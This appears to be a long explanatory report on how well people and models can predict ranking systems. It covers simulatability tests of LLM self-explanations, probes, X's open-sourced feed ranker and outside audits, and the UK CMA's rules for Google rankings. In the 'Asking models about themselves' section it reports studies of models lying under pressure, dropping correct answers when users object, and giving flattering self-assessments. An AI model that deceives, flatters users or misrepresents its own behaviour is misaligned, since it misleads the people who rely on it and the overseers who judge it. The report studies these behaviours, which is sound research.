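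Sparse autoencoders are a third method. A language model's vectors are hard to interpret because each number in them usually contributes to representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts a vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to rebuild the original vector from the few nonzero ones. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can name, such as a medical topic or a request for a price.

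*Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) applied this method to dense retrieval to trace which features change when a system adds words to a query. Replacing the original vectors with ones rebuilt from the features left the search results largely the same, so the features retain most of the information the retriever uses. But as with the soft counts in MiniLM, getting the features of a new text requires running the model on it.

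It is also unclear how useful the features are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a 2025 update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoders can beat simpler methods at one task, changing a model's behavior, but it also notes that the features may not be a complete list of what the model represents. An incomplete list is a particular problem for prediction because a missing feature could decide which of two close results ranks higher.

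None of these studies gives a formula for an LLM reranker and measures how closely it matches the reranker's scores, as Lu and colleagues did for MiniLM. A pointwise reranker would be the natural place to start, since it is the most similar to a cross-encoder. With a listwise reranker, researchers would have to repeat each comparison with many different lists.

Patching is also harder with rerankers that write out their reasoning. It works best when two inputs match word for word except at one point, so Chen and colleagues added a filler word to keep their documents the same length. If one extra word in a listing leads the model to write different reasoning, the two runs no longer line up, and there may be no matching activity to swap.

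## Testing whether explanations help people predict a model

A formula like the one for MiniLM takes specialists months to find, and few people could use it. Most people who want to predict a model get a simpler explanation, such as a chart of important words or the model's own account of its reasons. Researchers can test whether such an explanation helps people predict the model without knowing what happens inside it. An observer sees one input with the model's output, then guesses the output for a changed input, first without the explanation and then with it. If the guesses improve, the explanation contained useful information about how the model behaves.

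Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its outputs. An early study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), reported 2,166 responses from 39 tests of whether explanations help people make these predictions. Most tests since then have used models that answer questions or classify short texts, and hardly any have used models that produce rankings.

### A worked example

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that resembles ranking. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. The observer has to predict whether the model will still pick the show if the show is moved to the end of the list.

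The model picked the show in all 30 responses when it came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. The explanation would have made this prediction worse. Most observers who read the reasoning would probably expect the model to still pick the show when it came last, because moving a show down a list doesn't make it less popular. Without the reasoning, they might guess either way.

One case proves little, so researchers average over many changed inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a score called normalized simulatability gain:

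$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here *A* is the share of correct guesses with or without the explanation. If an observer is right about 70 of 100 changed inputs without the explanation and 79 with it, the gain is 9 points and the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A rise from 90 to 93 also gives 30%, because the explanation removes the same share of the mistakes. A negative score means the explanations misled the observer. The score becomes unreliable when the observer was already nearly always right, because at 98 out of 100, one extra correct guess gives an NSG of 50%.

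### Evidence that explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Most inputs described a person, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a patient had heart disease. The second input in each pair was usually another real record that differed from the first in one or two details. Five language models, none of them the strongest available, served as observers.

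Explanations helped with all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. NSG varied widely by subject. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong answer.

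Observers could not have avoided some of the remaining mistakes, because the models' answers are partly random. But an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for observers who read its explanations.

Most of the gain also had little to do with the models' knowledge of themselves. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so about nine tenths of the benefit remained.

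Some kinds of explanation also help more than others. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared several kinds using 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Three small models answered the questions, and GPT-5 mini, the observer, predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair. Reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote before its first answer raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while reading a justification written after that answer raised it by only 3 to 4. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but quoting the most influential word added almost nothing.

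In one example, the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. An observer who read this in the model's reasoning could tell that the model would decline to give a founding date for the Eastern office. This is a fact about the passage, so it would help predict any careful reader's answer. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24 points and about the other two models by an average of 18.

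### When the observers are people

The same two researchers, Hong and Roth, had tested people in January in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). In that study, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They guessed again after reading GPT-4's explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

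The study covered 700 guesses in each round, so the gain comes to about 15 extra correct ones. If, for example, 60 guesses changed from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six even if the explanations were useless. The increase in confidence is a problem that outweighs the small gain in accuracy, because a shop owner who knows they are wrong more than a third of the time will test a new listing before relying on it, but an overconfident one may not.

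The volunteers' notes suggest that people did well when the explanation contained a rule that also covered the follow-up question, and had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention. Some explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

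Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. On average, accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Some of the weaker model's gain may come from guessing more often. Without explanations, it answered only 40.5% of one kind of question correctly, below the 50% expected from chance, probably because it could decline to guess. Language models were also poor substitutes for these volunteers, because the two made the same guess on only about 60% of the questions that both answered.

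### Explaining unusual behavior

Karvonen and colleagues focused on behavior that a reader wouldn't expect. Their program runs a model on real users' prompts and picks out surprising responses. A second model then edits each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does. When the program renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake.

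Observers then judged whether an edit would change how often the behavior occurred. An edit counted as a change if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as no change if it moved the rate by at most 15. Both kinds of edit looked plausible, because the second model had selected every edit as worth trying.

Five language models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, served as observers. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B did not improve their predictions. The researchers then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from earlier investigations. The new explanations helped the weaker observers but made the strongest ones less accurate. They included confident claims about which edits would change the behavior, and these claims were often wrong.

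Tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help either. The researchers measured how often an observer gave a higher probability to an edit that mattered than to one that didn't. When predicting Gemma, Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a sparse autoencoder or either of two other tools. One of these tools describes the model's activity in ordinary English. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but identified the feature as the cause in only 3 of the 479 cases where it was.

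### Observers that ignore the explanation

Nearly all these tests used language models as observers because tests with people are slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed how relying on model observers can go wrong. The observers predicted the output of small text classifiers, including one that decides whether a biography belongs to a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. The classifier mislabeled about half of the test texts, so an observer who always gave the correct label would match its output only about 50% of the time.

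On several datasets, observers scored above 70% when predicting the classifier's output with only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They were solving the task themselves, and tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of their guesses. For the biographies, observers scored 71.2% both with a method that described the "dentist" category using words such as "teeth" and "dentistry" and with one that used "scholarship" and "professor".

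Researchers can stop observers from doing this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues then tried a fake explanation that revealed which label meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier works, and it beat every real method they tested.

An observer that ignores explanations pushes the measured gain towards zero, even if a person would have found them useful, while an explanation that gives away part of the task raises it. Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy without explanations, which removes what the observer already knew but not what the explanation gave away. They also swap explanations between models, which is a good check for this problem, and the result suggests that most of their gain came from this general help with the task. Poché and colleagues used observers that had at most 15 billion weights and did not write out their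 reasoning, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations.

### Why the results disagree

| Test | Changed input | Observer | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | A similar record or dilemma | Five language models | 11 to 36.5% of mistakes removed |
| Hong and Roth, June | Another question about the same passage | GPT-5 mini | Up 3 to 4 points, or 18 to 24 with step-by-step reasoning |
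| Hong and Roth, January | A follow-up question | Two language models | Up about 15 and 31 points |
| Hong and Roth, January | A follow-up question | 28 people | Up 2 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | An edited prompt | Five language models | No gain |

The results in the first and last rows probably conflict in large part because the tasks differ, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest. Mayne and colleagues chose ordinary records, for which a model's stated reasons may be roughly right. Karvonen and colleagues chose responses because they were surprising, which selects cases where the usual reasons fail. Explanations could therefore help on average and still be useless for the strange results that a search engineer most wants to predict.

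The two tests also gave observers different information to start with. In the February test, an observer without the explanation saw little more than a yes-or-no answer. In the August test, an observer without the explanation saw the model's whole response, which often already includes some reasons, so a separate explanation had less to add.

Strong observers have less room to improve, as the January results show. But this alone can't explain the August result, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help the weak observers either. Testing the February observers on the edited August prompts would help separate the effect of the task from the effect of the observer.

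Of the four studies, only the January one tested people, and its explanations came from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Newer models may explain themselves better. Even so, a large improvement in a language model's predictions is weak evidence that explanations would improve people's predictions too.

### Reading the model's internal state

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, can predict the model's behavior without any explanation in words. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict Llama 3.1 8B's final answer from its internal activity at the moment it finished reading a question, before it wrote out its reasoning.

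The probes were much more reliable on some sets of questions than on others, so the researchers had each probe answer only when its confidence was above a level at which it had been right at least 90% of the time on separate test data. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes answered 37% of the questions on average. Over 27 datasets, using the probe's answer when its confidence was high enough, and having the model generate text only when it wasn't, reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

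Probes could also predict some refusals. They made a confident prediction for 83% of the prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, and were right more than 90% of the time. They did worse when the model went on to write a long response, and they couldn't reliably predict whether an answer would be wrong.

For a reranker that writes out its reasoning, a probe might predict, before any text is written, which document the model will rank first. But the probe works only after the model has processed the exact query and documents, so a shop owner would still have to submit the new listing. The probe also wouldn't show which words to change.

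### Asking models about themselves

It would be simpler to ask a model what it would do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried this with nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine tests of behaviors such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For each test, they measured how often the model showed the behavior in different situations and compared the results with predictions from several sources.

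| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing its own past results | 0.19 |
| Another model, after seeing the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, but asked about AI in general | 0.28 |
| The measured behavior of other models | 0.53 |

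Models were no better at predicting themselves than at predicting "capable AI agents in general". Their answers were also flattering. Working from a description, they predicted rates of harmful behavior that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. The largest models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

This fits the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations. A model explaining a single answer can at least refer to the input, which gives it much more information than a question about its general behavior would.

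Training can improve such predictions. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to say whether an edit would change their behavior, and both then did about as well as Opus 4.8. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen3-8B predicted itself, so the useful information was in the record of past experiments. A search company could train a separate model on thousands of edits to listings and their effects on rank. That model might predict the effects of new edits well, but the company would then depend on a second network that nobody can understand.

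### Explanations of rankings

The closest thing to a simulatability test for rankings is a small experiment by Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*. Their method gives each word a share of the credit for a ranking. It removes different combinations of words from the query and documents, reruns the ranker, and measures how the quality of the ranking changes. A word's credit is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a reward among players:

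$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq M\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\right]$$

*M* is the set of all *m* words, *S* is any combination of those words that leaves out word *i*, and *V* is the ranking's nDCG when only the words in brackets remain. Suppose nDCG is 0.5 with neither "bicycle" nor "repair", 0.7 with only "bicycle", 0.6 with only "repair", and 1 with both. Adding "bicycle" raises nDCG by 0.2 if "repair" is absent and by 0.4 if it is present, so its credit is the average, 0.3. The credit for "repair" is 0.2, and the two credits add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 1.

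In a test of RankSHAP and three other explanation methods, thirty people each saw ten sets of five passages, with a chart of the words credited for the ranking, and put each set in order of importance. When the charts showed random numbers, people's order had a Kendall's tau of 0.23 with the order a BERT ranker had produced. The tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP's charts and between 0.43 and 0.52 with the other methods' charts. If there were no ties, people put about 78% of pairs in the same order as the ranker with RankSHAP, compared with about 62% with random charts. Each method was probably used for only about 60 rankings, so the gap between RankSHAP and its closest rival could easily be due to chance.

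Each chart came from the same ranking that people were trying to reconstruct, so the experiment didn't test whether they could predict a ranking in advance. The charts may also have revealed the query, which participants couldn't see. People who knew the query might have done just as well without a chart, but the experiment didn't test this.

Charts like these also leave out a lot. Chowdhury and colleagues had a program sort ten documents by the credits of the seven most important words. The resulting order had a tau of 0.59 with BERT's order and only 0.63 with BM25's, although anyone with BM25's formula can compute its order exactly. Much of the mismatch must therefore come from the form of the explanation, which records whether a word is present but not how often it occurs.

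Other studies have mostly asked people what they think of explanations. *LLM as Explainable Re-Ranker for Recommendation System* (2025) had five people rate how clear and persuasive a film recommender's explanations were. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) collected ratings from 216 people. High ratings are weak evidence that an explanation helps people predict a model, since GPT-4's explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy.

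A test by Yan and colleagues suggests that the reasoning some LLM rerankers write leaves out much of what determines the ranking, so it may be a poor explanation. They replaced their reranker's reasoning with other text and found that the real reasoning improved results by only 1.13 points compared with repeating the question to the same length. The test measured the quality of the results, not the order of particular documents.

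There appears to be no published test in which people predict how an edit will change a ranking. Such a test could show shop owners a query, the current results and a reworded listing, and ask whether the listing will move up. Some owners would get the ranker's explanation, some would get one from a different ranker, and the rest would get none. Researchers should also compare the owners' predictions with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that the ranker orders results as BM25 does. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026) found that three language models' rankings of news articles had a tau of 0.19 to 0.41 with BM25's. That rule would therefore have put about 60 to 70% of pairs in the right order without any explanation.

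## X's published ranking code and outside audits of its feed

X, formerly Twitter, first published part of its ranking code in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote in a post that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users" (quoted in Bekavac and Mayer, 2026, *A Code-Level Audit of X*). X has published much more since then, including a rewritten system in January 2026 and large updates in May and August, so outsiders can check how far his claim about predicting the feed holds.

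### From a user's history to a feed

The code ranks posts, without a query, for the For You feed, which users see by default when they open X. According to the documentation for the May release (X, 2026), candidates come from two sources. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix finds posts from all other accounts by a form of dense retrieval that uses a vector for the user's history in place of a query vector. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing muted words.

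A second part of Phoenix ranks the remaining posts. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model released by Musk's company xAI. It uses a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared to estimate how likely the user is to take each of about 15 actions on each post, from liking it to reporting it. It does not read the posts and judge which are best, as a chatbot might.

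In the May code, the ranking model uses ID numbers to look up learned vectors for a post and its author, and doesn't process the post's words. Rewording a post can therefore change its score only indirectly, for example through separate programs that check the text for spam or through readers' reactions.

### Adding up the predictions

The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

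$$\text{score}=\sum_{a}w_a\,P(a)$$

Here *P(a)* is the probability that this user will take action *a*, and *wₐ* is the weight of that action. The weight is positive for actions such as replying and negative for actions such as reporting.

The August release included the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. Social Media Today also gives the −234 figure. The August model predicts about 60 quantities, but this example uses only four, with made-up probabilities. Suppose a user follows two accounts that don't follow back. Post L is a photo of a dog, and post M is a complaint about parking.

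| Action | Weight | Probability for L | Adds to L | Probability for M | Adds to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.3% | 0.060 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.147 | | 0.173 |

Post M ranks first, although the user is much more likely to like post L. The order depends on very small probabilities. If the model estimated a 7 in 10,000 chance that the user would report M, instead of 5 in 10,000, M's score would fall to 0.126 and L would rank first.

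The weights apply to the probability that this particular user will report or like the post, not to the number of reports or likes it already has. Many people have mistakenly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468.

After computing the sum, the system multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, which would reduce M's score to 0.130 and put it behind L. It applies the same factor to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. For original posts by someone who follows the user back, it raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20. If that applied to L, its score would rise by 15 × 1%, to 0.297.

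Because X published the numbers, readers can check descriptions of this last rule against the code. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called it a "15x boost" to the reply predictor, according to 404 Media. In the published code, the rule adds 15 to a weight of 5, which quadruples the weight.

### What X published and what it kept back

| | 2023 | September 2025 | January 2026 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
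|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring formula | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights of the actions | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Trained ranking model | No | No | No | A small version | Not the one X uses |

The September 2025 release updated the 2023 code. Its 30 weights were all set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. PPC Land (2026) noted that the January release lacked the weights, the trained model, the training data and the code for advertisements, although Musk had promised to include it. According to helloai, the weights were still missing in May. A reader who had only the formula couldn't tell whether a post more likely to get a like would rank above one more likely to get a reply.

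The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the earlier code. X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules, saying that spammers could use them to avoid detection (Business Standard, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*).

The small model in the May release has two layers with four attention heads each, and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. Outsiders can run it on their own computers, and it would be much easier to reverse-engineer than MiniLM, which has 144 heads. But the two layers contain only a few million weights, so most of the archive is probably tables of vectors and other data, and researchers would have to explain those vectors too. A good description of the small model might also fit the production model badly.

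### From readable boosts to learned ones

The 2023 code contained preferences that anyone could read. Bekavac and Mayer found that if an author paid for a blue checkmark, the code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. A reader could therefore predict that buying a checkmark would double a post's score for users who didn't follow the author, whatever the post was about.

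Predicting how many people would see the post was harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time that the boost in reach could be less than twofold or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post. Doubling a post's score doesn't change its reach if the post is already first or still ranks too low to be seen. The 2023 system also took its probabilities from trained models, so even then people could read only part of the ranker.

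In the September 2025 code, these boosts were gone or sat in parts that no longer ran. Instead, the ranking model received the author's checkmark status as one of its inputs. The model might raise a paying author's score for some users and lower it for others, but the code doesn't show the size or direction of the effect.

X says it "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from its 2026 system. This is true of how the model judges relevance, which it learns from users' behavior, but people still set the weights, the factor of 0.75 and the bonus for mutual followers by hand. These are the easiest parts of the system to predict, like Google's hand-built signals.

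### What a reader of the code can predict about one post

Some predictions hold for any post. If a user has muted the word "parking", post M won't appear in that user's feed. If the chance of a reply goes up and everything else stays the same, the score can't go down. Someone who knew all the model's probabilities for a post could calculate its weighted sum.

Post M's author can predict from the code how the system will combine those probabilities, but not what they will be. They differ for every user and depend on the user's private history and on the production model, which X hasn't released. The code also doesn't show whether one of the withheld Grok systems will flag the post.

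If X published its production model, researchers could run it on invented user histories and posts, but its weights would be as hard to interpret as those of any large neural ranker.

Someone who reads X's published code without checking which parts still run could make confident predictions based on rules that X has dropped. Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 code, about 615,000 lines, by starting from the finished feed and tracing each decision back to the data behind it. They found 13 places where code in use depends on something X didn't publish. They also found 36 references to settings that appeared to be missing, but these belonged to unused code left over from 2023.

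A claim that something has no effect is especially hard to check. The same code includes a Grok-generated label for a post's political leaning, with a comment that it "does not affect the recommendations". The audit found nothing in the release that uses the label for ranking, but X also runs unpublished systems that could read it.

### Scoring each post separately

Phoenix removes one source of unpredictability by blocking all connections between candidates, as InvariRank does, so replacing or reordering the other candidates can't change a post's weighted sum.

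A post's score remains valid when the post appears among different candidates, so X can save computation by storing up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and reusing them if the user refreshes the feed.

A post's position still depends on the other posts. If an author has several candidate posts, the highest-scoring one keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. If the author of post M had another post with a higher score, M would drop from 0.173 to 0.108 and fall behind L. The system also spreads out posts that are too similar, reorders posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable content, and may lift one little-seen post from a small account to around 15th place. People can read these rules, but they need the scores of all the other posts to apply them.

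### Ways to audit a feed from outside

Researchers can also study a ranker without access to its code by observing what it shows people. They mostly use three methods, which also work for search engines.

One way to audit X's feed is to create automated test accounts, often called sock puppets. Researchers decide whom each account follows and what it clicks, then record what it sees. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes that this keeps a real person's activity from affecting the results. But real people may behave differently from the test accounts, so their feeds may differ too.

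*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) had AI agents operate such accounts on X. Political posts made up 38% of the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, and about 43% of the For You feed, a relative increase of 14.2% (95% confidence interval 9.1% to 19.8%). Toxic, polarizing and right-leaning posts were also more common in the For You feed.

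A second method is to ask real users to donate data, usually through a browser extension that records their feeds. This captures what they see, but volunteers may not be typical users, and extensions often work only on desktop computers.

The third is a field experiment, in which researchers randomly change what real users see and measure the effects, sometimes without the platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers using a browser extension that reordered and added posts on Facebook, X and Reddit before they reached the screen. 9,386 people kept the extension installed for at least a week. This design shows how people respond to a different ranker, but not how X's own ranker treats a post.

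A test on Bluesky, a rival network with thousands of independently run feeds, comes closer to predicting how a feed will treat a single post. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 feeds. In 33% of the sets, a feed showed one copy and left out another. Authors whose posts a feed had never shown before scored 0.061 lower on a scale where first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. That is about the difference between 10th and 26th place. Even someone who understood perfectly how the feed handled text would often be wrong if they predicted a post's position from its text alone.

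### An experiment with 4,965 users

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on X's own ranker, combining a field experiment with donated data. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users to the For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

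Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the For You feed made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 25.2% with the For You feed and 19.6% without it. Switching from the For You feed to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that users kept following the accounts they had found through the For You feed. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the study, so they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

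Several hundred participants also ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts | Following | For You |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

The differences are clear because the researchers had more than 268,000 posts from each feed. But a user reading 100 posts would see only two or three extra conservative ones, and wouldn't know which they were.

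### Why findings go out of date

Gauthier and colleagues studied the 2023 ranker, which X has since replaced. In their data, the For You feed had about 8% more political posts than the chronological feed, compared with 14.2% in the newer audit with AI agents. The new ranker may explain the difference, but so could the use of test accounts instead of real users, or different definitions of a political post.

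X can also change its ranker during a study without telling the researchers. Retraining the model may change the probabilities even if the published code stays the same. If a retrained model put the chance of a reply to post M at 3% instead of 4%, M's score would fall to 0.123 and M would rank below L.

The weights change too. Bekavac and Mayer cite 2023 figures in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In the August 2026 code, it counts 10 times as much. When a study found that X's feed promotes posts designed to make people angry, Bier replied that the ranker had once favored replies but that this was "no longer true" because X had since changed how it treats replies between friends. Angry posts may have become less common, but confirming that would require a new audit.

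Frequent code releases would help researchers date their findings. In January 2026, Musk promised an update every four weeks, but the first large one came almost four months later. The older code received only two substantial updates between its first release in March 2023 and September 2025, although Musk had said X would change its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours.

### The argument over openness

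Musk argues that X is open about its algorithm and its competitors aren't. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes him as admitting that the algorithm "is dumb and needs massive improvements", but he adds that people can at least watch X try to improve it. In August, X went beyond publishing code by letting outside researchers train and run the Phoenix scoring system before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). X also began testing a tool that shows some users whether it has put labels on their accounts or posts that limit their reach, which they couldn't learn from reading the code.

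John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the January release was a "redacted" version that only gave the impression of allowing an audit. X included the weights in the August release, which addressed part of this criticism.

Another objection applies to any release without the trained model. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued that X's preferences are now built into the model rather than the source code. If angry posts get more replies, a model trained to predict replies will score them highly, even if nobody writes a rule that favors them. PPC Land similarly argued that the model could rank posts with links lower, even though the code contains no penalty for them.

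These arguments show only that a preference could exist without appearing in the code. Testing for one requires an audit of the feed or access to the trained model. With access, researchers could give the model pairs of posts that differ only in whether the author has a checkmark and compare the scores, as Bekavac and Mayer suggest. Thousands of pairs would give a good estimate of the average preference.

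Outsiders also can't be sure that X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk promised to release the whole codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches it. Until that happens, researchers could test some of the published rules with donated feeds. For example, if X reduces the score of an author's second post by 37.5%, posts by the same author should appear together less often than they would without the rule.

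## The UK's requirement that Google explain its rankings

X chooses how much to publish about its ranker, but Google will soon have less choice in the United Kingdom. On June 17, 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to rank unpaid search results by fair criteria, warn websites about important changes, and give them a way to complain. Google has until December 17, 2026 to comply. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* contains the binding text, which applies until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or withdraws it.

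The CMA acted partly because website owners had complained that ranking changes were expensive and hard to predict. Its *Consultation* (2026) mentions a specialized search company that may spend 500 to 1,000 staff hours on one complex update. Another business pays about £100,000 a year for outside tools to help it understand how Google ranks pages. The CMA expected earlier notice and better explanations to reduce such costs.

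### What Google may not take into account

Google must apply "objective and non-discriminatory criteria" when ranking search results. It may not consider whether a website advertises with Google, has another business deal with the company, has used its legal rights against the company, or has kept its content out of Google's AI features. Google must also judge its own services, such as YouTube, by the same criteria as equivalent services from other companies. New search features can be exempt from this last duty for up to six months while Google tests them. The rule covers only unpaid results, including those within AI Overviews and AI Mode.

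If Google complies, a shop owner can firmly predict that canceling the shop's Google advertising won't in itself lower the shop in unpaid results. This prediction holds for every page and query, like the guarantee that comes with a monotonic signal. But the owner can't confirm it by watching the rankings, because the shop may drop for some other reason in the same week.

A regulator would also find it harder to check for favoritism toward advertisers in a learned ranker than in a hand-built one. Engineers can show that a network doesn't receive a site's advertising status as an input. But the network may still rank advertisers higher on average if, for example, they tend to have more detailed product pages, and detail may be a legitimate sign of quality. A higher average rank for advertisers would therefore not prove that Google broke the rule.

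The CMA wrote in January that it had seen no direct evidence of unfair ranking decisions, but added in a footnote that it had not yet assessed Google's ranking systems in detail, for example through an algorithmic audit. Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) presents the finding as the result of a 12-month investigation in which the CMA collected data, documents and explanations from engineers, which makes it sound better supported than it is.

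### Which changes require notice

Google must give advance notice of a "material change", which can be either of two kinds:

| | Actionable change | Significant and explainable change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Publishers can do something to avoid or reduce its effect on their ranking | It may shift rankings significantly, and Google can explain it |
| Minimum notice | 30 business days | 15 business days |
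| The CMA's examples | Policies against site reputation abuse and back button hijacking; changes to SafeSearch's default setting | BERT; the new AI search box; the February 2026 update to Google's Discover feed |

The examples from the CMA's final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), differ greatly in how much a website owner could predict from a notice. One is site reputation abuse, which means placing content on another company's well-regarded website so that it ranks better than it would alone. When Google acted against this, one coupon company lost more than 80% of its UK turnover, while stand-alone coupon sites were unaffected. A newspaper that hosts another company's coupons could tell from such a policy that its coupon pages were at risk, without knowing anything else about the ranker.

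A notice about BERT would have been much less useful. Google could have announced that it would soon pay more attention to the context of words in a query, but site owners could not have used that to predict which pages would rise or fall.

The definition of the second kind also leaves a gap, because Google doesn't have to announce a change that it can't explain and publishers can't act on, however much the change affects rankings. The CMA probably intends "explainable" to be an easy test to meet, since it asks only what is changing and why. BERT meets this test because Google could explain why it introduced the model, although Nayak later struggled to tell a court what DeepRank had learned. A change can therefore be explainable in the CMA's sense even if it involves a ranker that its own makers don't understand.

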